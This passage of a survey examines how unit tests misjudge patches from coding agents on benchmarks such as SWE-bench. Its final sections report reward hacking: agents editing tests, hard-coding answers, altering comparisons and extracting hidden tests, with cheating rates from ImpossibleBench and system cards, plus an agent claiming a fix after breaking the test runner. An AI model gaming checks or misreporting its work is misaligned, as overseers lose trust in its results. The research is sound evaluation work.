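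| Model writing the tests | Tasks where the tests reproduce the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column, which Lu and colleagues call the joint validation rate, gives the percentage of tasks where the tests reproduced the bug, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every correct one. GPT-5.6-sol's rate was 9.21%, although its tests reproduced the bug on 59.29% of tasks. So in about five out of six tasks where its tests reproduced the bug, they also accepted a wrong patch or rejected a correct one. The top three models' rates are too close to rank them.

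This standard is harsh because one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails a task. The averages are less sensitive to the number of patches. On average, GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Some of the other correct patches were probably rejected by a broken test that also failed on the reference patch. Some runs also ended without a usable result, which counts as neither accepting nor rejecting the patch.

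Writing a test that reproduces a bug is easier than writing one that recognises a fix. To reproduce the bug, a test only has to fail on the buggy program and pass on the fixed one, and these usually differ plainly in the behaviour that the issue describes. A test that recognises fixes has to give the right result on patches that its author has never seen. Wrong patches often handle the example in the issue but fail on some other case, so the test needs to cover that case too. Correct patches may differ in their error messages or in how they treat cases that the issue doesn't mention, so the test shouldn't check these.

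A test that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for the web server Caddy was too lenient in one way and too strict in another. Caddy's `default_bind` option sets the network addresses on which the server listens, and the server failed to start if the option listed more than one. The test reproduced this bug, but it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list of addresses was empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejected a patch that they accept. Overall, it rejected 66.2% of the task's wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

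The issue doesn't mention the order or the empty list. The first patch counts as wrong only because of a choice the developers made in their own tests, which a model working from the issue could not have known about. Some of the mistakes in the table are probably of this kind, although Lu and colleagues tried to exclude tasks whose official tests were too weak or too closely tied to the reference patch. They also dropped tasks on which a panel of models consistently reproduced the bug, so the rates describe unusually difficult tasks. Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced 87.8% of the bugs on SWE-bench Verified.

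### ExecCritic's separate test and repair agents

Tao and colleagues built a system, ExecCritic, that gives the test and the patch to different agents. The test agent receives the issue and the old code, and never sees the repair agent's work. A program that the paper calls a harness runs the tests and controls what passes between the two agents. The process has five steps:

1. The test agent submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a structured description of the behaviour it checks.
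2. The harness runs the test on the unrepaired code. The test has to fail cleanly, meaning that it runs properly and reports a failure, rather than stopping because of a missing package, for example. The test agent gets up to five attempts at this.
3. The harness freezes the first test that qualifies, and neither agent can change it afterwards.
4. The repair agent writes a first patch from the issue, and the harness runs the frozen test on it. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch immediately.
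5. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output, but not the code of the test, and can revise the patch up to five times. It can also submit a patch that still fails if it thinks the test is wrong. After the fifth revision, the harness submits the latest patch regardless.

If the test agent never produces a test that fails cleanly, the harness submits the first patch without any revision.

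Freezing the test stops the repair agent from weakening it to get a pass, but also means that nobody can correct a bad test. Although the two agents are separate, both use the same model in the main experiments, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, so they may still misread the issue in the same way.

One of the paper's examples comes from Django issue 14765, which calls for an assertion about the type of an argument named `real_apps`. The repair agent's first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true, so it skipped the check for an empty list, which Python treats as false. The test agent had written a test that required an assertion error for an empty list, and the patch failed it. The repair agent then changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, which also covers an empty list. The revised patch passed the test, and the harness submitted it. The two agents did not make the same mistake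 here, which is the purpose of separating them.

The clean failure in the second step is only weak evidence that a test is correct, since a test that no program could pass would also fail on the unrepaired code. The harness can't check the test against the reference patch, because a real project wouldn't have one yet. Tao and colleagues therefore used reference patches only to train the test agent and to measure how good its tests were.

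They first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 recorded runs of a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To score a test, they ran it on the old code, on the reference patch, and on up to eight other patches that the official tests had already labelled as correct or wrong. The score depends partly on balanced accuracy:

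balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected)

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes without a valid test | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the old code or fails on the reference patch | 0 |
| The test reproduces the bug; balanced accuracy is below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The test reproduces the bug; balanced accuracy is at least 0.8 but below 1 | 0.5 |
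| The test reproduces the bug; balanced accuracy is 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose a test reproduces the bug and is run on four correct and four wrong patches. If it accepts all eight, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, and the reward is 0.2. A test that rejects all eight also gets 0.2. A test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects three of the four wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and gets a reward of 0.5. Only a test that classifies all eight correctly gets the full reward, so the test agent can't earn a high reward just by reproducing bugs. A successful attempt also loses half its reward if it takes over eight more turns than the shortest attempt with the same reward.

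Lu and colleagues offer some independent support for training on more than whether tests reproduce the bug. They trained a model on recorded runs of another model writing tests, and selected the runs either by whether the tests reproduced the bug or by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. With the same amount of training data, the second method raised the share of correct patches accepted from 44.0% to 50.3%, and the share of wrong patches rejected from 59.0% to 64.4%. The model's success at fixing bugs on SWE-bench Verified rose only slightly, from 69.5% to 70.2%. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

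### When a test makes the repair worse

Tao and colleagues measured how much the source of the test matters by giving the same repair agent tests from different authors. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
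| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Weak tests reduced the untrained repair agent's success rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, whereas GPT-5.6-sol's tests raised it to 65.3%. The success rate was higher with tests from agents whose tests reproduced the bug more often. The untrained test agent's tests reproduced the bug 22.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% after training and 87.8% for GPT-5.6-sol.

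Apart from random variation, the loss must come from correct first patches that a test rejected and the repair agent then broke. A test that accepts a wrong patch can't make the result worse than having no test, because the first patch goes to the official evaluation unchanged in both cases. The net loss of 3.9 percentage points is about 20 of the 500 tasks.

Training the repair agent barely reduced this loss. It still lost 3.7 points with tests from the untrained test agent. One likely reason is that it had trained with feedback from official tests, so it rarely had reason to disregard a failed test. When Tao and colleagues trained it with generated tests instead, the final success rate with the trained test agent was 70.9%, compared with 72.6% after training with official tests.

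With both agents trained, ExecCritic solved 72.6% of the tasks, 11.4 percentage points more than the untrained repair agent solved without tests. Training the repair agent added 7.1 points before it saw any tests, and feedback from the tests added the other 4.3. Tao and colleagues say that the overall gain is not compute-matched, because the full system also uses computation to write tests and revise patches. Revision took an average of 13 additional turns in the 120 runs that entered it, but the test agent can use up to 60 turns on every task. The comparison also does not show how well the repair agent would have done if it had used this extra computation for independent attempts.

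Good tests also helped a much stronger repair agent, but only on one of two benchmarks. When GPT-5.6-sol wrote both the test and the patch, feedback from the test raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, the rate rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, whereas official tests raised it to 73.4%. A typical task has three fail-to-pass tests on Pro and one on Verified. ExecCritic's test agent aims at one behaviour per issue, so it may leave much of a Pro task unchecked, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

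### Several tests and a debugger

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, found the same weakness when they gave an agent tests from specialised test generators. On 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 solved 74 when it wrote its own tests, and 71, 71 and 73 when each of three generators wrote them instead. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that a better test generator produces better patches.

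All three versions solved two or three fewer bugs than the original agent among those where the generated test failed even on the reference patch. An agent that tries to satisfy such a test is aiming at the wrong behaviour. But the results were hardly better where the test did reproduce the bug, ranging from one fewer bug solved to two more. Guo and colleagues examined bugs of this kind that the original agent solved but a version with a generator did not, and found that the test often covered only part of what the issue required.

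In one case, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese characters as codes such as `\u4e2d`. The bug affected both the editing form and the read-only page, and each needed its own fix. The test, from e-Otter++, checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken.

SWE-Doctor tries to avoid this by listing the requirements in the issue and writing a separate test for each. An agent then runs the tests in a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show the values of its variables, and records where the fault seems to be, what went wrong and how the error reached the line that failed. SWE-Doctor rejects the diagnosis if the agent hasn't looked at the running program. A different agent uses the requirements and these records to write the patch, and checks it against both before submitting it. SWE-Doctor doesn't ask this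 agent to make the tests pass.

Across five models, SWE-Doctor solved an average of 75.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while mini-SWE-agent solved 73.7%. The gap was larger on the Python bugs in SWE-bench Pro, where SWE-Doctor solved 59.4% and mini-SWE-agent solved 50.5%. SWE-Doctor also cost more, at $0.43 per bug on Verified compared with $0.23, and $0.64 on Pro compared with $0.52. As with ExecCritic, some of the gain could come from the additional computation.

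A smaller experiment on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Pro suggests that the debugging step helps most when the tests are wrong. SWE-Doctor solved 28 of the bugs with the step and 24 without it. The step made no difference where the generated tests reproduced the bug, and both versions solved 60% of those cases. Where the tests failed even on the reference patch, the success rate was 53.1% with debugging and 40.6% without it, the same as for mini-SWE-agent. The sample is small, but the result is plausible, because a test with the wrong expected value still runs the faulty code, and an agent that watches it run can learn where the fault is without relying on that value.

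## Test suites that accept wrong code or reject right code

Developers make mistakes in their tests too, and researchers studied the consequences long before language models wrote patches. Automated repair programs at the time changed code until its tests passed. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from several of these programs. Most of the patches that passed the tests amounted to deleting the functionality in question, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Deleting a feature also removes its crashes, so such a patch passes if no test checks that the feature still works.

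In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that earlier evaluations had judged patches by the same tests that guided the repair, so they used independent tests. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. However, Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers overfitted too, and that the tools did no worse than the novices. According to Wu and colleagues, repairs guided by stronger test suites did better on the held-out tests, at least for the small programs in the study.

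An agent working on SWE-bench can't see the held-out tests, so it can't fit its patch to them. Even so, these tests can accept an honest mistake or reject a good fix. The table shows five ways this can happen, using the earlier `initials` function, which should return `A.L.` for "Ada Lovelace":

| Fault | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No test runs the behaviour | No test tries a name with a hyphen | Wrong code passes |
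| A test runs the code without checking it | The test checks only that the function returns some text | Wrong code passes |
| The expected result is wrong | The test expects `A.K.` | Right code fails |
| The task never stated the requirement | The test also needs a function named `split_name` | Right code fails |
| The harness is broken | The software that runs the tests misreads their results | Either |

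### Behaviour that no test runs

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still count as resolved. Wang and colleagues ran every available test file on 877 plausible patches that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed, excluding failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

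In one of these cases, the task was to make Django write session data in an older format. CodeStory's patch passed the official tests but failed a test in another file that used Django's existing function for reading the older format.

The full suite still covers only what the developers thought to test. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to compare an agent's patch with the reference patch. It traces how existing tests reach the changed code, then prompts GPT-4o mini to write a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. It runs each test 20 times on both patches and discards those with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

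One of the differences came from a bug in SymPy. SymPy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates, but when automatic evaluation was off, it also rejected ordinary points. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the faulty check when evaluation was off by putting it under a new condition, `if evaluate:`.

CodeStory's patch made ordinary points work and passed the official tests. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with a truly imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off. The reference patch raised an error, but CodeStory's patch allowed the invalid point.

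### Why a difference is not yet an error

Two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable. In one task, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a program tried to save certain figures for later use. With the reference patch, a reloaded figure still has access to its canvas, the object it draws on, but with CodeStory's patch the canvas is empty. The issue required only that the crash be fixed, so Wang and colleagues could not decide whether CodeStory's patch was correct. In other cases, the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour, or the reference patch contained a change unrelated to the issue.

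Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Eleven of the wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, and six fixed only part of it. The other five made unnecessary changes or contained plain coding errors. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every developer test.

From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches were wrong. They applied the sample's error rate, 22 in 77, to all 260 patches and added 23 that failed a developer test without PatchDiff finding a difference. The estimate counts every uncertain patch as right, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%.

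Both figures are shares of the patches that passed, so neither is a false acceptance rate. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 623 failed the official tests. If all 623 were wrong, and about 97 of the patches that passed were also wrong, the tests accepted about 97 of 720 wrong patches, or about 13%. The rate would be higher if some of the 623 were correct patches that the tests rejected.

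### Code that a test runs without checking

Django's command-line tools print through an object called `OutputWrapper`. Programs often hold text back and print it in batches, and a call to `flush()` is meant to print it at once. In Django's wrapper, this call had no effect on the underlying output. The official test for the fix does the following, in simplified form:

```python
stdout.write("Working...")
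stdout.flush()
stdout.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Here `underlying_flush` is a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave this task to two small open models. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced the same patch in both of its runs, adding a line to the end of the wrapper's `write` method:

```python
self._out.flush()
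```

Every write now flushes the output, but calling the wrapper's own `flush()` still does nothing. The test passes anyway, because the assertion requires only that a flush happened, and each of the two writes caused one. The other model, Devstral Small 2, gave the wrapper a working `flush()` method and also passed, so the test doesn't distinguish the two patches.

To tell them apart, Gao cleared the mock's record after the write and then called `flush()`. Devstral's patch passed this version and Qwen's failed. Qwen's patch arguably still does the job, since text that `write` has already flushed doesn't need flushing again. However, it crashes on output objects that can write but have no `flush()` method. Those objects worked with the original code and with the reference patch.

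The assertion is a weak check even on the reference patch, where it still passed after Gao removed the test's call to `flush()` and bypassed the wrapper's writes. Python seems to have flushed the wrapper while discarding it, because the assertion failed once Gao kept the wrapper in memory. A stricter test would clear the record just before calling `flush()` and check it right after.

### Expectations that a correct patch can't meet

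The reference patch has to pass the official tests, so if a test expects the wrong result, either the reference patch contains the same mistake or the result conflicts with the task description. For example, the ticket for the Django `__isnull` task proposes an error, but the test expects a warning. PatchDiff can't expose a mistake in the reference patch, because it corrects its generated tests to match what that patch does.

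A more common problem is a test that requires something the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

The audit found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked functionality that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

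One task is to make a diagram tool in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, read type hints. The official tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the reference patch created but the issue never mentions. A correct patch without a function of that name fails before any test in that file can run. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one. The tests check all three, so a model can fix the bug it was told about and still fail.

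The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 struggled with them. A model is likely to fail when the tests are unfair, so choosing tasks this way also selects for unfair tests. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and nobody audited the 362 tasks outside this group in the same way. Still, all 82 had passed OpenAI's earlier screening by three developers, which was meant to remove tasks like these.

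Very strict tests also favour a model that has seen the project's later code. The tests for another Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, although the description doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning on this task that Django may have added the parameter around version 4.1. A model without this knowledge could write an equally good patch and fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

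### Faults in the harness

Even a sound test gives wrong feedback if the harness records its result incorrectly. SWE-bench's harness runs the tests and uses a parser to extract each result from the printed log. *UTBoost* (2025) identifies parsing errors in the original harness. Misreading a line can turn a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure, and rerunning the test won't correct this, so the parser needs repair. The 2015 audit by Qi and colleagues found related problems, including harnesses that judged a program by a weak substitute for its output.

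A patch can also stop the harness from working. Gao describes a run in which Devstral edited Django's `call_command` function and used a name without importing it. Django's test runner calls this function during startup, so the runner crashed before reaching either requested test. The agent still reported the bug as fixed. Three Qwen runs on the same issue also broke startup, but those agents did not claim success.

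Similarly, in a task on pytest, which uses its own code to run its tests, Qwen accidentally deleted a return value that pytest needs to start. When Gao restored it, the tests ran and showed that the original bug was still there. Gao records such results as "unknown" rather than as failures, because a crash during startup happens before the test can check the code's behaviour.

### What stricter tests reject

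Adding tests is the obvious remedy for a suite that accepts too much. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did this for SWE-bench Verified with a four-step procedure based on GPT-5:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the official tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact words of an error message.
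2. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. This is called program slicing. The model then adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
3. The model writes up to two deliberately wrong patches, called mutants, that still pass the official tests. Three model judgements, decided by majority, determine whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and really behaves differently from the reference patch.
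4. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model adds a test to reject it. If a mutant that behaves like the reference patch fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One mutant concerns a file format for astronomical data that ignores capitalization, so a file can mark a missing value with `NO`, `no` or `No`. The mutant accepts only `NO` and `no`, but it passes the official tests because they don't include `No`. The fourth step therefore calls for a test that does.

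The 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard produced 11,041 patches that passed the official tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In the same comparison, the additional tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 patches.

Most of the improvement over the model's first set of tests came from mutants, which show where a test runs the code but tries too few inputs or checks too little of the result. The first set rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests to reach more lines of code, found by slicing, raised this only to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251.

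Some of the strengthened tests were also wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose new tests still followed the reference patch too closely. In one of these, pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values. The reference patch fixed this with a function that shortens the displayed text, in this case to 42 characters. The new test required at most 42 characters, although the issue doesn't mention a length limit and the function's default is 240. The test would therefore reject a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default.

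Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for the 53 tasks before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Without these tasks, there are 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total. The 53 tasks therefore account for 501 rejections, about 9.5 per task, compared with 3.8 per task for the others. The official tests for the 53 tasks may have been unusually weak, or the corrected tests may still be too strict.

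The reported false-negative rate of 10.6% is a share of tasks (53 of 500). The false rejection rate for patches is not reported.

The way the rejected patches were reviewed is another reason to doubt that all 2,184 were wrong. Two of the researchers examined 100 of them and assigned each a type of error, including 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, but had no category for patches that were correct or impossible to judge. Wang and colleagues placed two thirds of their sample in such a category. SWE-ABS may produce fairer tests than PatchDiff because it tries to remove details specific to the reference patch, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

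These judgements can be debatable. One Django task, for example, involves changing how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. The official test uses only a text password, while the strengthened test uses a number, which makes all 25 patches fail. Yu and colleagues count this as an error, but the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Django's maintainers would have to decide whether it needs to support them.

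Even a low false rejection rate would matter here, because most plausible patches are probably correct. PatchDiff's lower estimate is that 11 in 100 are wrong. At that rate, additional tests that caught 80% of the wrong patches and rejected 10% of the correct ones would reject about nine wrong patches and nine correct ones out of every 100.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers,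 five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This figure refers to the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified, because the filter looked at every task. It could still be too low, since the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so faults that the filter missed would not have been found.

In the audit, the engineers also chose overly lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal overly strict tests than lenient ones. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. On 97 of these tasks, their new tests rejected a patch that had passed the original tests. This suggests that lenient tests are more common on Pro than OpenAI found, although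 some of those rejections may be mistaken too.

A model can pass some broken tasks. The best model in OpenAI's account passes 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests may have accepted incomplete fixes, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

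### Patches that work but remain insecure

A program can give the right result for every ordinary input and still let an attacker take control of it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for patches with this flaw in 1,030 runs by seven agent systems. The systems worked on 150 Python security tasks, some taken from real vulnerabilities and others written as exercises. All seven used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

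The patches first had to be valid Python and pass the available functional checks. The security scanner Bandit then searched them for dangerous code, and a scoring formula checked for combinations such as user input with a call that runs commands. The researchers reviewed the flagged patches by hand and confirmed that 170 were insecure despite passing the functional checks.

In one task, a program built a shell command from outside input. This is dangerous because the shell treats some characters as the start of a new command. If the program expects a file name, an attacker could enter `report.txt; rm -r data`, and the shell would process the file and then delete the `data` folder. The agent's patch limited the input's length and renamed some variables but still passed the input to the shell. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

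Bai and colleagues classify about 48% of the 170 patches as leaving out a necessary protection, 31% as introducing a new vulnerability, and 21% as adding an inadequate defence.

The 170 patches come from 16.5% of all runs, including runs whose patches failed the functional checks, so the share among patches that passed must be at least as high. The automated checks may also have missed some insecure patches, and the researchers reviewed only flagged patches. But these were security tasks and the model was weak, so the figure provides little evidence of how often current agents leave ordinary bug fixes insecure.

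Some of the seven systems include a reviewer model, but these reviewers did not stop the 170 insecure patches. The study doesn't show how often such reviewers catch vulnerabilities, because it counted only those that remained in the final patch.

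## Passing the tests without doing the task

Weak tests do more damage when an agent works towards passing them. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a case in which GenProg, an early code-repair program, had to produce a sorted list. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed it by returning an empty list. GenProg's procedure kept whatever passed, without any concept of the task or intention to deceive.

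Training can also push a coding agent to pass the tests without doing the task. If the score in reinforcement learning comes from a test suite, a trick that passes gets the same reward as a real fix. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The self-correction loop adds pressure during the task, because an agent that can't find a real fix may look for another way to pass.

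An honest but incorrect patch can pass the same weak test. If the only test of the earlier `initials` function uses "Ada Lovelace", it accepts both a patch that overlooks hyphenated names and one that returns a stored answer for that name. An agent could have written the first patch without seeing the test, but the second depends on which name the test uses. The test results can be identical, so telling the patches apart often means reading the code or the agent's log.

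Researchers have observed agents gaming tests in several ways. Some edit the tests or the script that runs them. Some hard-code answers for the known inputs, either as special cases or in a lookup table. Others change how the program compares values so that the test's comparison always succeeds. Still others keep hidden state so that the same input gives different results at different times. Agents have also looked up the published fix or extracted hidden tests from the evaluation environment.

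Reward hacking is not always easy to distinguish from an honest attempt. Gabor and colleagues show a solution in which Claude Code solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all larger ones, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. They call this a heuristic solution and count it separately from reward hacking, because it could pass for a best effort at a problem the agent couldn't solve.

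### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the problem of telling the two apart by building tasks that no honest patch can pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4 then changed the tests to contradict the task description, in two versions. For `initials`, they might look like this:

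```python
# One-off version: a single wrong expectation
assert initials("Ada Lovelace") == "A.K."

# Conflicting version: the original test and a contradictory one
assert initials("Ada Lovelace") == "A.L."
assert initials("Ada Lovelace") == "A.K."
```

A SWE-bench version was kept only if its changed tests failed on both the reference patch and the unrepaired code. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. It was skipped for the contest problems because they had no standard solutions.

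The agents could read and edit the tests, and submit up to ten times. But the prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, which gives a simple measure:

cheating rate = impossible tasks passed / impossible tasks attempted

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 gamed the contest problems much less, passing 2.9% of the one-off versions and 1% of the conflicting ones. However, o3 still passed 33% of the conflicting contest problems.

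The models also differed in how they gamed the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 edited tests, added special cases, altered comparisons and kept hidden records, using each method in more than 14% of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of theirs.

An agent that breaks the instructions may not be trying to deceive. Real SWE-bench tests often require details that the issue doesn't mention, so an agent could reasonably treat a one-off test as a clue to what the developers want. One task was to make Django's MySQL code use the option name `database` instead of the deprecated `db`. The changed test required the old option to take precedence if both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood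 the task.

This defence is harder to make for the conflicting tasks, because no ordinary function returns two different results for the same input. But an agent can also pass them by correcting the contradictory test, which Gabor and colleagues say would arguably be desirable if the prompt hadn't forbidden it.

The cheating rate counts only tricks that worked, so it measures skill as well as willingness. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher rates, although the newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7. It may also explain why models passed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks. On a hard task, an agent may still need to understand much of the codebase to make a trick work.

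All of these models are from 2025. Some newer figures come from system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gamed 37.5% of Anthropic's impossible coding problems with no special instruction and 20.0% when instructed not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts, and the smaller differences could be noise. Anthropic's problems also differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so we can learn little about progress since 2025 by comparing the two sets of rates.

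Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. The card has a section on reward hacking in training environments, but its table of contents lists no separate test with impossible coding tasks.

### Large programs and held-out tests

Impossible tasks show what agents do when they have no honest way to pass, but most real tasks can be passed honestly. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench from 30 tasks in which the agent writes a whole program from a specification. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

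The agent can see an average of 59 tests per task, each of which checks one feature. Another 93, on average, are held out and combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The reference program passes both sets. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between them:

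gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Most agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps between the two scores of about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding system chose which version of the program to develop further.

The gap was larger for bigger programs. At the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, it grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The figure in the paper's abstract is 28 points, with no mention that it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The average gap also grew. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

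In the clearest case of gaming, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers, which Codex had obtained from an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search system that controlled the run, ranked programs by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

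Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because the held-out tests add no requirements to the specification. But they found few deliberate exploits in the generated programs. Far more programs had features that worked separately but not together, or missed edge cases. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find the columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and an honest programmer could easily have made the same mistake. So most of the gap probably comes from incomplete work, although the paper doesn't break the gap down by cause.

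Two other results support the same conclusion. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features is difficult. A compiler that nobody had optimised for SpecBench also had a gap, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler under human supervision in a separate project, which used a standard suite of over 900 C programs. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite used in its development contained no such programs.

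Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like a blind spot in the tests. About half of the held-out tests came from the same suite that guided the compiler's development; otherwise, the gap might have been larger. For comparison, the median gap on this task was 55 points for the agents that AIDE controlled.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the visible tests by having an agent write the same programs without seeing those tests. The gap in those runs would show how much harder the held-out tests are, and any further gap in the ordinary runs would come from working towards the visible tests. A low gap is not necessarily good. Some of the compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

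### Judging the code or testing it

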